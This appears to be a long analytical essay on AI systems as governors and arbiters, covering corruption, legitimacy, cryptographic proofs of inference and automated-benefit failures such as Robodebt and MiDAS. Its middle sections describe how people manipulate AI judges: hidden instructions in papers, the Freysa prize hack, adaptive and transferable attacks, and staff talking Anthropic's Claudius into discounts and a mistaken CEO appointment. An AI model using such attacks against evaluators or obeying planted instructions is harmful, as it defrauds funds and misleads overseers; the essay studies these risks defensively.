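An AI governor's consistency over time depends on the company that supplies the model. Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o consistently followed precedent, but OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT a year later, on 13 February 2026. beSpacific's *Shifting Sands, A Cautionary Tale* notes the retirement in a warning to courts about building on technology they do not control. A human court also changes as judges retire, but they seldom all retire at once.

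### Bribery

*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* takes Rama's argument that nobody can bribe Diella further and suggests that AI could help organisations reach standards such as "99.99" per cent reliability at not being corrupt. That figure is a hope rather than a measurement. A test would compare prices, the number of bidders and later convictions in similar tenders with and without an AI evaluator.

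There is a serious argument that AI governors could make corruption easier to detect. An official who takes a bribe to depart from the rules can pass the decision off as judgement, and nobody can rerun that decision to check it. If a program scores the bids for a contract, an auditor can run the same bids through the same version again and see whether the scores match.

However, as the Albanian allegations illustrate, corruption can move to the people who run the software, and whoever configures it can be worth a larger bribe. Suppose that 40 officials each award 25 contracts a year. Someone who corrupts one official influences only 25 contracts and risks being noticed by the other 39. If one AI governor awards all 1,000, he needs only the person who sets the weights for price, experience and delivery time. This may not even require a crime, because a minister can openly order weights that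 favor a friend's company. The software would apply the new weights, whereas human officials can refuse such an order or leak it to a newspaper.

Automation therefore concentrates the opportunity for corruption, which makes it more valuable to corrupt people but also easier to guard. One configuration file with a public history is easier to watch than 40 people. Whether Albania would gain from its planned system depends on whether outsiders can see that file and act on what they find. A system can also be biased without anyone taking a bribe. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) starts from the worry that an AI clerk could slip ideological bias into a judge's work, and says the judge "can only do so much" about it.

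### Speed

Trading programs act in fractions of a second, so human supervisors mostly learn what they did afterwards. United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, an August 2026 article by Tshilidzi Marwala, observes that high-frequency markets tend to evolve faster than regulators can track. It gives the example of pricing algorithms that learn, without any agreement between the firms, to hold prices steady instead of competing. An AI governor could in principle spot such a pattern and change a fee or a trading limit before a human committee could meet.

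That is plausible, but the article includes no measurements of an AI regulator at work. Exchanges already have automatic rules that halt trading after a sharp fall, and these are a better comparison for an AI governor than a human committee is. The rules are fast and need no AI, and traders can read them in advance. To improve on them, an AI governor would presumably have to distinguish a panic from a justified fall in price, under conditions unlike those in its training data. Its speed would also leave people less time to object. The argument for automatic decisions is much stronger for a ten-minute pause in trading than for an order that seizes a borrower's collateral.

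### A neutral third party

An American firm and a Chinese firm in a dispute over a shipment of machine parts may not trust each other's courts. They could use international arbitration, but it is expensive, and each side may suspect the arbitrators of favouring the other. The firms could instead agree on one version of one AI model, test it on past disputes, and give it both sets of documents. The model has no nationality and does not depend on the winner for future work. In the war crimes experiment, at least, GPT-4o did not respond to the way the briefs portrayed the defendant.

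A model that is neutral between two parties can still lean towards one view of contract law. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that it is wrong to break, or something closer to an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that this debate now carries over to language models, and that choosing a model has become a legal judgement. If the Chinese firm often pays damages to get out of bad deals, it will prefer a model that leans towards the option view. The firms would then argue about models much as they now argue about arbitrators.

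The parties can reduce this problem by naming the model in the original contract, before either knows which of them will later want to break it. They would also need to specify what happens if the vendor withdraws that model. No clause helps much when the dispute involves the vendor or the government that regulates it. That is the normal situation for two rival states, since the strongest models come from companies in a few countries.

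The claim also concerns trust. The experiments on judges and models recorded how models decide, but did not test whether a government would accept an unwelcome ruling from a model made in its rival's territory, which is probably the harder question.

### AI that writes the rules

The five claims are mostly about AI that applies rules people wrote. Two older projects, both published in final form in 2022, examined whether AI could write better rules.

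Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, designed income taxes using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Each simulated worker chose how to work and trade so as to maximise its expected total of β^t × u(C, L) over all periods t, where u is satisfaction, C is consumption after tax, L is labour, and β is a number that makes later periods count for less. A planner set the tax rates to maximise a social welfare function, a formula that scores the whole economy. Training the workers and planner together can be unstable, because workers change their behaviour when taxes change, and the best taxes then change too. The researchers therefore let the workers adapt to random taxes before introducing the planner.

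The AI planner found the best tax schedule in a simple economy where economists can calculate it. They had no such answer to check against in a more complex simulated world. The first paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported that the planner's taxes in that world achieved a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than the best-known formula from tax theory, even though the simulated workers had learned to game the taxes.

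The improvement depends on the formula. Suppose schedule A yields an output of 100 and an equality score of 0.6, while schedule B yields 80 and 0.7. If welfare is output times equality, A wins 60 to 56. If the designer squares equality because she cares about it more, B wins 39.2 to 36. Computation cannot determine whether she should square it. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up that aimed at more realistic simulations, describes itself as a proof of concept and states that its researchers do not endorse the learned policies for actual policymaking.

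*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reaches much the same assessment five years later. It credits the planner with finding tax schedules that the standard theory misses, but adds that their ranking depends on the choice of welfare function and on people responding only in the ways the simulation allows. Real taxpayers have many other responses, such as moving abroad or paying an accountant. Research on automated rule design has spread in the meantime, and Marwala's article for United Nations University says that such design already benefits digital advertising and logistics, though the article gives no figures. It also warns that a learning system may do perfectly in tests and then adopt strategies nobody foresaw.

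DeepMind had an AI, rather than a programmer, choose the formula for sharing out money. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), its researchers had people play an investment game for real money. The players started with unequal sums and could pay into a common pot, and a rule determined each player's share of the proceeds. The researchers trained the AI to design a rule that players would vote for. Its rule partly made up for the unequal start and gave less to players who held back their money. It won a majority of votes against rules designed by people and against standard ones, such as dividing the pot equally.

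This better answers the question of whose values count, because the people who lived under the rule judged it. But players in a short game have only small sums to lose. In a real economy, a system that searches for any rule that can win 51% of the vote might find one that strips the other 49% of their wealth. Constitutions exist partly to prevent such rules, and the training objective contained no equivalent protection.

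### Accuracy and the right to decide

An AI governor that did well on all of these tests would still face the objection that accuracy on past cases does not make a decision legitimate. If a model had correctly predicted the winner of every election for 50 years, people would still not let it choose the next parliament in place of a vote, because the vote is what gives the winner the right to govern.

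An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues that people should expect AI systems to make much better decisions than humans on a range of consequential subjects. If that is right, insisting on human decisions would harm people, such as defendants who stay in jail because a judge misread them. Rost (2026) replies in effect that better decisions are not enough. He argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in intelligence. He tested an imagined superintelligent authority with limited powers against six conditions, including accountability and legitimacy, and it failed four. People can hold an official to account partly because they can follow what she did and see where she went wrong.

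Posner's lecture makes the related criticism that the reasons today's models state may not be what drove their decisions. This is fair, but the war crimes experiment found the same fault in the federal judges' written reasons, so human judges are not clearly more candid. The better argument for human judges is that they are appointed under a law that voters can change, a higher court can overrule them, and they have to live under the same law.

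How much this matters depends on whether the people affected had a choice. The tiler and her customer can agree to let a model settle their $3,000 dispute, and their agreement gives the decision most of the legitimacy it needs. A bail defendant hasn't agreed to anything and can't take his case elsewhere. A 24.7% reduction in crime would be a strong reason for a legislature to consider letting an algorithm decide bail, but the legislature would still have to vote for it.

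## How parties can manipulate an AI arbiter

The experiments on bail and on judging measured how models perform on files that nobody had written to mislead them. An arbiter that controls money will also receive files that were. Suppose the maintenance fund tests a model on 1,000 old claims and it gets 999 right. Its error rate of 0.1% would stay about the same if new claims resembled the old ones. But a dishonest contractor needs to find only one kind of mistake. If she works out what was odd about the file the model got wrong, she can write her next ten claims the same way, and the arbiter may get all ten wrong.

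A party to a dispute can choose which evidence the AI arbiter sees, so she can report the test run that passed and leave out the one that failed, as people have always done with human judges. Because the arbiter is a model, she can also have software write 500 versions of her report, show each one to a similar model, and submit the version that scores best.

Much of the evidence on this comes from scientific publishing, where AI models now help to review papers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and institutional records on the subject. They count it as manipulation when someone shifts an evaluator's verdict without a matching improvement in the evidence, and they concede that a higher score alone can't distinguish manipulation from clearer writing. This makes defence harder, because a filter can look for planted instructions,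 but a report phrased to please the model contains nothing to remove. They also conclude that tests on a fixed set of papers can overestimate an AI reviewer's reliability once authors can observe, query and adapt to it.

In September 2025, Buterin warned that AI that allocates funds is vulnerable to the cruder method, planted instructions. CryptoSlate quotes him as saying the near-term result would be a "big value-destructive splat". He was responding to Eito Miyamura, the head of an AI data governance company, who had shown that a stranger's calendar invitation could turn ChatGPT against a user who had connected it to her email. An arbiter that reads claimants' files has the same weakness.

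### What happened when people tried

In November 2024 the makers of a game called Freysa gave an AI agent control of a pot of cryptocurrency and invited the public to try to talk it into handing the money over, for a fee per message. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players made 482 attempts. The agent refused 481 of them, but the last one tricked it into releasing the whole pot, about $47,000.

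The price of a message rose during the game, reaching $444.36 by the end, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in a blog post, *0xfreysa/agent* (Willison, 2024). At that price, a player who expected to win $47,000 should have paid for another message if she thought it had more than about a 0.95% chance of success. The average message had a far lower success rate, but a player with a good idea could have had better odds. Willison also pointed out that anyone could read the agent's instructions and source code, so players could plan their messages in advance. Freysa was a game that invited attacks, and it is weak evidence of how often they would succeed against a newer model. It is better evidence of motive, since nearly 200 people paid to attack a pot smaller than three of the fund's contractor payments.

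Scientists have tried something similar, with less money at stake. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, examined 18 papers posted online as preprints that contained instructions to AI reviewers, hidden from human readers. Most demanded a favourable review, and a few also outlined the praise to give. At least one of these instructions seems to have had little effect. When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested it on two papers, the average rating of one rose from 8.3 to 8.7 and the other stayed at 8. But the model already rated both papers highly, which left little room for improvement, so the test can't show what the instruction would do for a weak paper.

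In the third case, people manipulated an AI with ordinary messages rather than hidden text. In 2025 Anthropic, working with the AI safety company Andon Labs, had a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees talked Claudius into discount codes, price cuts after the fact and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, partly because Claudius also sold metal cubes for less than they cost.

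Yet Claudius refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. It had learned to resist requests that looked dangerous. A request for 10% off doesn't look dangerous, and neither does a false claim for $20,000, because it looks like an honest claim.

The second phase used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports much better results with customers who acted in good faith, but adversarial customers still found ways to exploit Claudius. Anthropic also appointed an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and the number of refunds tripled. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared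 many of its blind spots, so an appeal from an AI arbiter to a second copy of it may be a weak safeguard against manipulation.

In one episode Claudius had to act as a governor rather than a shopkeeper, when employees voted on a name for the AI chief executive. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular option, and Claudius accepted this claim. It then confused the choice of a name with the choice of a chief executive and announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job. The people running the experiment had to take back control.

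Anthropic had not given Claudius any new defences against manipulation, and doing so would probably have helped. The company suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made Claudius act like a friend who wants to be nice. Attacks by staff also declined over the months, seemingly because the novelty wore off. An AI managing a treasury could not count on a similar decline, because people would still have a financial motive to manipulate it after the novelty had gone.

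### Success rates against newer models

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a much larger test of hidden instructions. They had 12 models review 898 papers from two leading AI conferences, once as written and once with an instruction that only a machine would read. They treated a score of 8 out of 10 as good enough for acceptance. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B gave 8 or above to between 56% and 71% of the papers they had originally rated lower. GPT-5.4 did so for only 1.8%.

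Age alone does not explain this large difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model in the test, raised more than 60% of the weak papers at each conference, while GPT-5-mini, nine months older, raised no more than about 8%. A fund that replaces its model with a newer one could therefore become easier to defraud.

The low figure for GPT-5.4 also comes from a weak test, because Li and colleagues used one fixed instruction for the main comparison and did not adapt it to each model. When they varied the wording on Gemini 3 Flash, the weakest versions had much smaller effects, while the strongest controlled nearly every outcome. An attacker with money at stake would look for the strongest wording, so results with a fixed instruction probably understate what she could achieve. However, nobody had added defences to these models.

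Attackers who search for what works have had more success in studies. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack that adapts as it goes succeeded against AI judges up to 73.8% of the time. Using a committee of models lowered the success rate to 39.4% with three models and 26.8% with five.

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of 15 attack methods and seven defences on 12 models, which found weaknesses in every type of model. The choice of template for the judge's instructions could change the judge's resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points. The fund's members might write that template without realising that it affects security. The researchers who ran the test also attacked a commercial judging service run by Alibaba. Its defences stopped the standard attacks, but a combination of methods raised average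 scores from about 1.5 to over 6.

### The price of a thousand attempts

Even a very low success rate per attempt offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, that is about 63%.

Suppose the prize is $1 million and each attempt costs $1. The attacker spends at most $1,000 for a 63% chance of winning it. To make attempts lose money on average, the fund would have to charge more than p times the prize, here $1,000, for each one, and honest contractors would have to pay it too. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

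| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts | Fee above which an attempt at $1 million loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% | $100 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | $1,000 |
| 1% | 9.6% | over 99.9% | $10,000 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | $100,000 |

The $2,500 that the roofer paid to file with the American Arbitration Association would deter attacks on a $1 million prize only if they succeeded less than 0.25% of the time. The 1.8% success rate against GPT-5.4 is about seven times that. The fee is a much better deterrent for her $18,000 claim, where an attack would need about a 14% chance of success to be worth the money.

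The chance that repeated attacks succeed depends on whether the attempts are independent. If a model is immune to everything an attacker knows how to do, her thousandth attempt will fail like her first, even if the average success rate across many attackers is 0.1%. But attempts can also be related in a way that helps her. She may learn from each refusal and make better attempts later. And if exactly one of 1,000 known tricks always works against the arbiter, trying each of them once is certain to succeed, whereas 1,000 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would succeed at least once only 63% of the time. Attackers usually do learn, so calculations that assume independence are more likely to underestimate the risk to a badly defended arbiter than to overestimate it.

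Limits on attempts therefore help a good deal. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, limiting a contractor to ten claims a year instead of 1,000 cuts the chance of at least one success from 63% to 1%. To enforce the limit, the fund has to know who its claimants are. On a blockchain, one person can open 100 accounts in a few minutes and use them to make all 1,000 attempts.

### Open or closed

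The fund must also decide whether to publish its model, the dilemma behind Buterin's advice to tread carefully with AI as the rules.

If the model is closed, the members have to trust whoever runs it. They can't confirm that the operator used the model they agreed on, used the same one for every contractor, or let it decide a relative's claim instead of approving the payment himself.

If the model is open, anyone can inspect it, but anyone can also download it and attack it. The contractor can then make her 1,000 attempts in private, with no filing fees, no limit on claims, and no one to see her fail. If each reading costs her a cent of computing time, the search costs $10. The fund receives only the successful claim and can't tell from it that she tried 999 others first.

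Even if the arbiter's model is closed, attackers can practise on a substitute. Different companies train their models on much the same text with similar methods, so the models tend to share weaknesses. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that between 50.5% and 62.6% of attacks transferred from one open model to another. If each of the contractor's attacks has an independent 50% chance of carrying over, three claims give her a nearly 88% chance of at least one success against an arbiter she has never seen. Transfer to a closed commercial model may be less reliable, since these figures come from open ones. But an arbiter that publishes its decisions gives attackers examples they can use to train a closer imitation.

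Secrecy is also easy to break, because the people who run the model can copy it or sell private access to it, and a fund holding $2 million would give them a reason to. A leaked copy may go undetected, and it leaves the fund with all the disadvantages of an open model without the benefit of outside inspection.

### Proving which model ran

Cryptographers have a partial answer: keep the model secret but prove that it ran. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without revealing them. When a claim arrives, he runs the model and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced this answer from this file and discloses nothing else about the model. The smart contract pays only if the proof is valid, so he can no longer swap in another model to favour a relative.

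To build the proof, the operator rewrites the model's computation as a large set of equations. Most of that computation is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum of products. A method called sumcheck can verify a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge that a false sum would almost certainly fail. For steps that are awkward to write as equations, the operator instead proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

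Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. In early 2024 Buterin put the overhead at about 200 times the ordinary computation for some operations. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured 249 to 341 times for one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters, and they cite published systems that range from 24 to about 1,000 times. These figures cover different operations and models, so they don't show that the overhead has risen, but for many systems it remains hundreds of times the ordinary computation.

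This may be less of an obstacle for an arbiter than it sounds. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a whole pass of the 7-billion-parameter model over a file of about 1,500 words would take about 25 minutes on one graphics processor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a model of that size with the same proof system, and 2.4 seconds to check the result. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, even a 25-minute proof adds less than a dollar to a $20,000 decision. Model size is a harder limit. The reviewed systems that Xia and colleagues list go up to 13 billion parameters, and a model that reasons at length before it answers needs a proof covering every word it writes. One vendor claims, in a blog post without peer review, to prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens (word fragments) a second. For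 now, the fund might have to accept a weaker model if it wants to verify the output.

The fund could use cheaper checks if it accepted a weaker guarantee. It could run the model inside a sealed chip that certifies what it computed, but it would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. It could also pay several operators to run the same model and investigate whenever they disagree, which works if at least one of them is honest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a faster protocol that records an entire run in 5.8 milliseconds, but it replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with less established ones about how well models can be told apart.

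A proof of what ran still leaves the operator with a readable copy of the model. To make it harder for an insider to sell access, the fund can use encryption that lets the operator run the model without being able to read its weights, or split the weights among several operators so that none of them has the whole set. These techniques protect secrecy but don't prove what ran, so a fund that wants both secrecy and proof has to pay for both. It would still need limits on claims, because an attacker can learn from the arbiter's answers even when its workings are hidden.

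### A valid proof of a wrong decision

If the contractor's file contains an instruction that makes the model answer "pay", the proof is still valid, because the agreed model did read the file and give that answer. The contract then sends the money. The proof stops a dishonest operator from faking the model's answer, but it doesn't stop a dishonest claimant from manipulating the model. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), which presents one such proof system, states that it does not address attacks on the model itself.

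The proof may not even rule out tampering by the operator if the software has a flaw. Xia and colleagues tested one public version of a proof system and found that the proof did not depend on the values of the model's weights, so it still passed when they changed the weights. They attribute this to that version's code rather than to the method, but the fund's members would still see the proof pass.

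The attack on Mango Markets in October 2022 shows how much a system can lose even when every part of it works as designed. Mango, a trading and lending platform on a blockchain, used no AI. An oracle supplied the prices it used to value customers' collateral. A trader bought enough of the platform's own thinly traded token to multiply its price within an hour. The oracle passed on the new price, the platform raised its valuation of his position, and he borrowed about $110 million of other people's deposits against it. He later returned about $67 million after negotiating with the platform's DAO. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but a judge threw out the convictions the following year.

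Mango's software ran correctly, so a proof of correct execution would have passed. The trader manipulated the price that the software relied on. An attacker can similarly give an AI arbiter false evidence, such as a fake test report. She can also try to confuse the model itself with a prompt injection, which Mango's attacker could not do. He had to spend millions of dollars to move a real price, whereas a prompt injection only requires writing text.

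### The defenders' reply

Defenders of AI governors have two good answers to these problems. The first is that the weakness is temporary. Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the blockchain company EigenLayer, replied to Buterin that developers would solve jailbreaks "fairly quickly", according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025). GPT-5.4's 1.8%, against 67% for GPT-4o-mini, is the best evidence for his view. The second answer, suggested by another respondent, is that smart contracts could restrict what the AI can do. Payment delays and caps, for example, would reduce the prize in the calculation above.

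The fall from 67% to 1.8% is real, but it matters less to the fund than it would to a conference, which can tolerate a few bad papers. At 1.8%, someone who files 39 separate claims has about an even chance that at least one gets through, again assuming independence, and one is enough if the arbiter can pay out the whole treasury. For Kannan's prediction to hold, attackers who adapt would have to succeed so rarely that searching for a working attack costs more than the prize. None of these tests has shown a success rate that low for any model.

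People manipulate human judges too. Lawyers choose sympathetic clients and flattering facts because these can sway a judge, as they did the federal judges in the war crimes experiment, though not GPT-4o. Officials also take bribes, and a tired committee can miss a forged test report.

Human judges can be corrupted too, but an AI arbiter gives parties more chances to find a trick that works. A party with a copy of the model can argue the same case to it 1,000 times in private and erase its memory after each failure. A lawyer before a human judge gets one hearing, or perhaps two with an appeal, and if she tries something outrageous, the judge can remember it, report her and warn colleagues. A trick that works on one judge may also fail on the next, whereas one that works on a widely used model works wherever people have installed it. Buterin's preferred alternative, competing models with human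 spot checks, is partly meant to restore the variety found among human judges.

Punishment is the defence that carries over best from human institutions. Li and colleagues note that the ICLR conference now treats hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct, a serious threat to a scientist whose name is on the paper and whose career could suffer. The roofer and the builder are in a similar position, since each knows who the other is and has good reason to read the other's file closely. An anonymous account that claims from a shared treasury has no reputation to lose, and no opponent reads what it submits, so the fund would be relying on the model alone.

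## How one error becomes a mass failure

An AI governor can do great damage even when nobody attacks it and everyone involved is honest. Suppose a state agency uses software to check whether people on unemployment benefit have hidden earnings. A mistake in how the software treats irregular work causes it to send payment demands to 5,000 people who owe nothing.

Before automation, an official usually had to establish that each person owed the money. But sending a letter costs less than investigating, so the agency now asks the recipient to prove that she doesn't owe it, perhaps with payslips from a café that closed three years ago. If she complains, a clerk at the same agency checks her file against the same rule and confirms the result. Meanwhile, the agency's managers see record totals for fraud detected and money recovered. False debts add to those totals just as real ones do, so the managers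 may take years to notice that anything is wrong.

### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose the agency makes N = 100,000 decisions, each with a probability p = 2% of being wrong, and each wrong decision costs somebody $1,000. If the errors are independent, the agency should expect Np = 2,000 mistakes, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)), or about 44. The total will almost certainly fall between 1,850 and 2,150. The agency could set aside $2.2 million for compensation and would hardly ever run short.

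Now suppose instead that the software has a 2% chance of containing one flaw that makes every decision wrong. The average is still 2,000 mistakes, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000, and the standard deviation is 14,000. The average loss is $2 million in both cases, so a cost-benefit analysis based only on averages would treat the two cases as equally risky, although in the second the agency could lose $100 million.

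A good track record is also weak evidence against a shared flaw. If five agencies each bought a different system of the second kind, the chance that all five had perfect results would be about 90%.

Real systems fall between these extremes. If the errors in any two decisions have correlation ρ, where 0 means independence and 1 means that all decisions are right or all are wrong, the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]). When ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 1,400, more than 30 times the figure for independent errors. Human officials' mistakes are correlated too, because officials use the same manual and answer to the same managers, but a single program that decides every case can make ρ much higher.

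The loss also depends on how long the flaw lasts. The total is n × f × c × t, where n is the number of decisions the agency makes a month, f is the share the flaw affects, c is the cost of each wrong decision, and t is the number of months before someone stops the system. The table uses 2,000 decisions a month and a cost of $1,000 per error.

| Share of decisions the flaw affects | Stopped after 1 month | Stopped after 12 months | Stopped after 50 months |
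|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40,000 | $480,000 | $2 million |
| 100% | $2 million | $24 million | $100 million |

A flaw that affects everyone for a month does as much harm as one that affects one person in 50 for over four years. An auditor who reads only 150 randomly chosen files has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error caused by the rarer flaw, if she knows what the right answers are. She then has to persuade someone to act, which was the main difficulty in Australia.

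### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

Averaging income over the year works for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits don't have one. Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits, or A$6,500 in total.

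If a recipient could not explain the discrepancy, the government decided she owed the money, and it could take it from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account. Joel Townsend, the director of Monash Law Clinics, says in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* that the scheme effectively shifted the burden of proof onto recipients.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government has conceded that it had no legal basis for debts based on income averaging alone, so in law every one of those debts was an error. Some of these people did owe money, and the settlement has a category for those whose recalculated debts were at least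 as large as the amount the government had collected.

Officials had the information to prevent this before the scheme began. In late 2014, government lawyers raised concerns that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and in February 2015 a document for ministers reported advice that the law would have to change. By 3 March, the proposal for cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way income was assessed would not change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had seen the earlier advice. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, found that he "chose not to inquire" why the advice no longer appeared.

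On appeal, a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The scheme kept making the same mistake about everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bringing them to senior officials. It also concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the beginning of 2017, about a third of the way through the scheme, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent.

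The government had expected a package of measures, mostly this one, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead the scheme lost money. Bill Shorten, a later minister, quoted the Royal Commission's estimate that it cost A$971 million in total and A$565 million net. That was before the government agreed in 2025 to pay A$475 million in compensation, on top of A$112 million from an earlier settlement. With legal and administrative costs, the new settlement could reach A$548.5 million. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025) puts total repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion, which probably includes debts the government cancelled before collecting them.

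The harm was not only financial. The court noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt, and the settlement allows some people close to them to claim for psychiatric illness. The court approved the settlement in June 2026 and expects the last individual claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further than Robodebt, because it accused people of fraud as well as calculating what they owed. When it found a discrepancy between an employer's records and an unemployment claim, it automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) that claimants had 10 days to respond online or 14 on paper. If they missed the deadline,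 the system recorded that they had knowingly misled the state.

Certain multiple-choice answers on the questionnaire led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant also stated that she had made an honest mistake. Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS was not programmed to determine. It could still impose a penalty of two to four times the overpayment and then intercept tax refunds to collect it. The agency billed one woman for $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty after she failed to answer a questionnaire it had posted to her online account ten months after her benefits ended.

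The state stopped these automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases decided since October 2013. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed. Staff reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher reversal rate, 93%, for just over 20,000 computer-only cases at an earlier stage of the review.

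These percentages measure wrong findings of fraud. Most of the people whose fraud findings the state reversed had been overpaid, but hadn't intended to deceive anyone. A person who accidentally misreports her wages may still have to repay the excess, but she shouldn't also owe a penalty of four times that amount.

The other 22,589 cases had gone to an investigator, and the state still reversed 44% of them. That is a very bad result for human review, although the investigators may have received the harder cases. The errors arose partly because staff could use the same decision rules as the computer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported, about halfway through the agency's review of such cases, that 72% of the reversals involved wages averaged over a whole quarter. This is nearly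 the same mistake that Australia made, and in these cases investigators made it by hand.

Few people appealed, and the state resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from this period through appeals, about 7% of the total. The 85% reversal rate suggests that most of those who didn't appeal were innocent too. Many of them learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

Even a prompt protest could fail to stop collection. The lead plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) had protested a demand for $19,910 on time. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. In September the agency reviewed his submission and accepted that he had done nothing wrong. It later returned the money.

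A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the computer's recommended decisions, and that review might have prevented many of these errors. But it had also recommended spreading earnings over time and changing a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", a reluctance that may have been a useful safeguard.

In April 2016, a state audit found that the agency needed to better explain why it accused people of fraud (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). The automatic decisions had stopped by then. Based on the state's figures, the agency made roughly 3,000 fraud findings a month while decisions were automatic, so an audit in the first months could have spared tens of thousands of people an accusation.

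The state said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 it settled a class action for another $20 million, seven years after the plaintiffs sued (State of Michigan, 2022). A 2019 ruling had limited the class to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015. People who lost money earlier, when the system was new and few outsiders understood it, were too late. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law.

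### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare scandal combined a harsh rule with a model that helped decide whom to investigate. The tax authority paid parents an allowance in advance and checked later whether they had used it properly. For years it applied the rule in an all-or-nothing way. A parent who had received €12,000 but couldn't prove that she had paid €400 of her own share of the costs might have to repay the full amount.

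The authority also used a risk model trained on past files to score applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. An error rate like Michigan's would be hard to calculate, because the model only selected cases, and officials then applied the rule that ruined people.

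The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and later recognised well over 30,000. It promised each at least €30,000, so the minimum bill was above €900 million before any larger claims.

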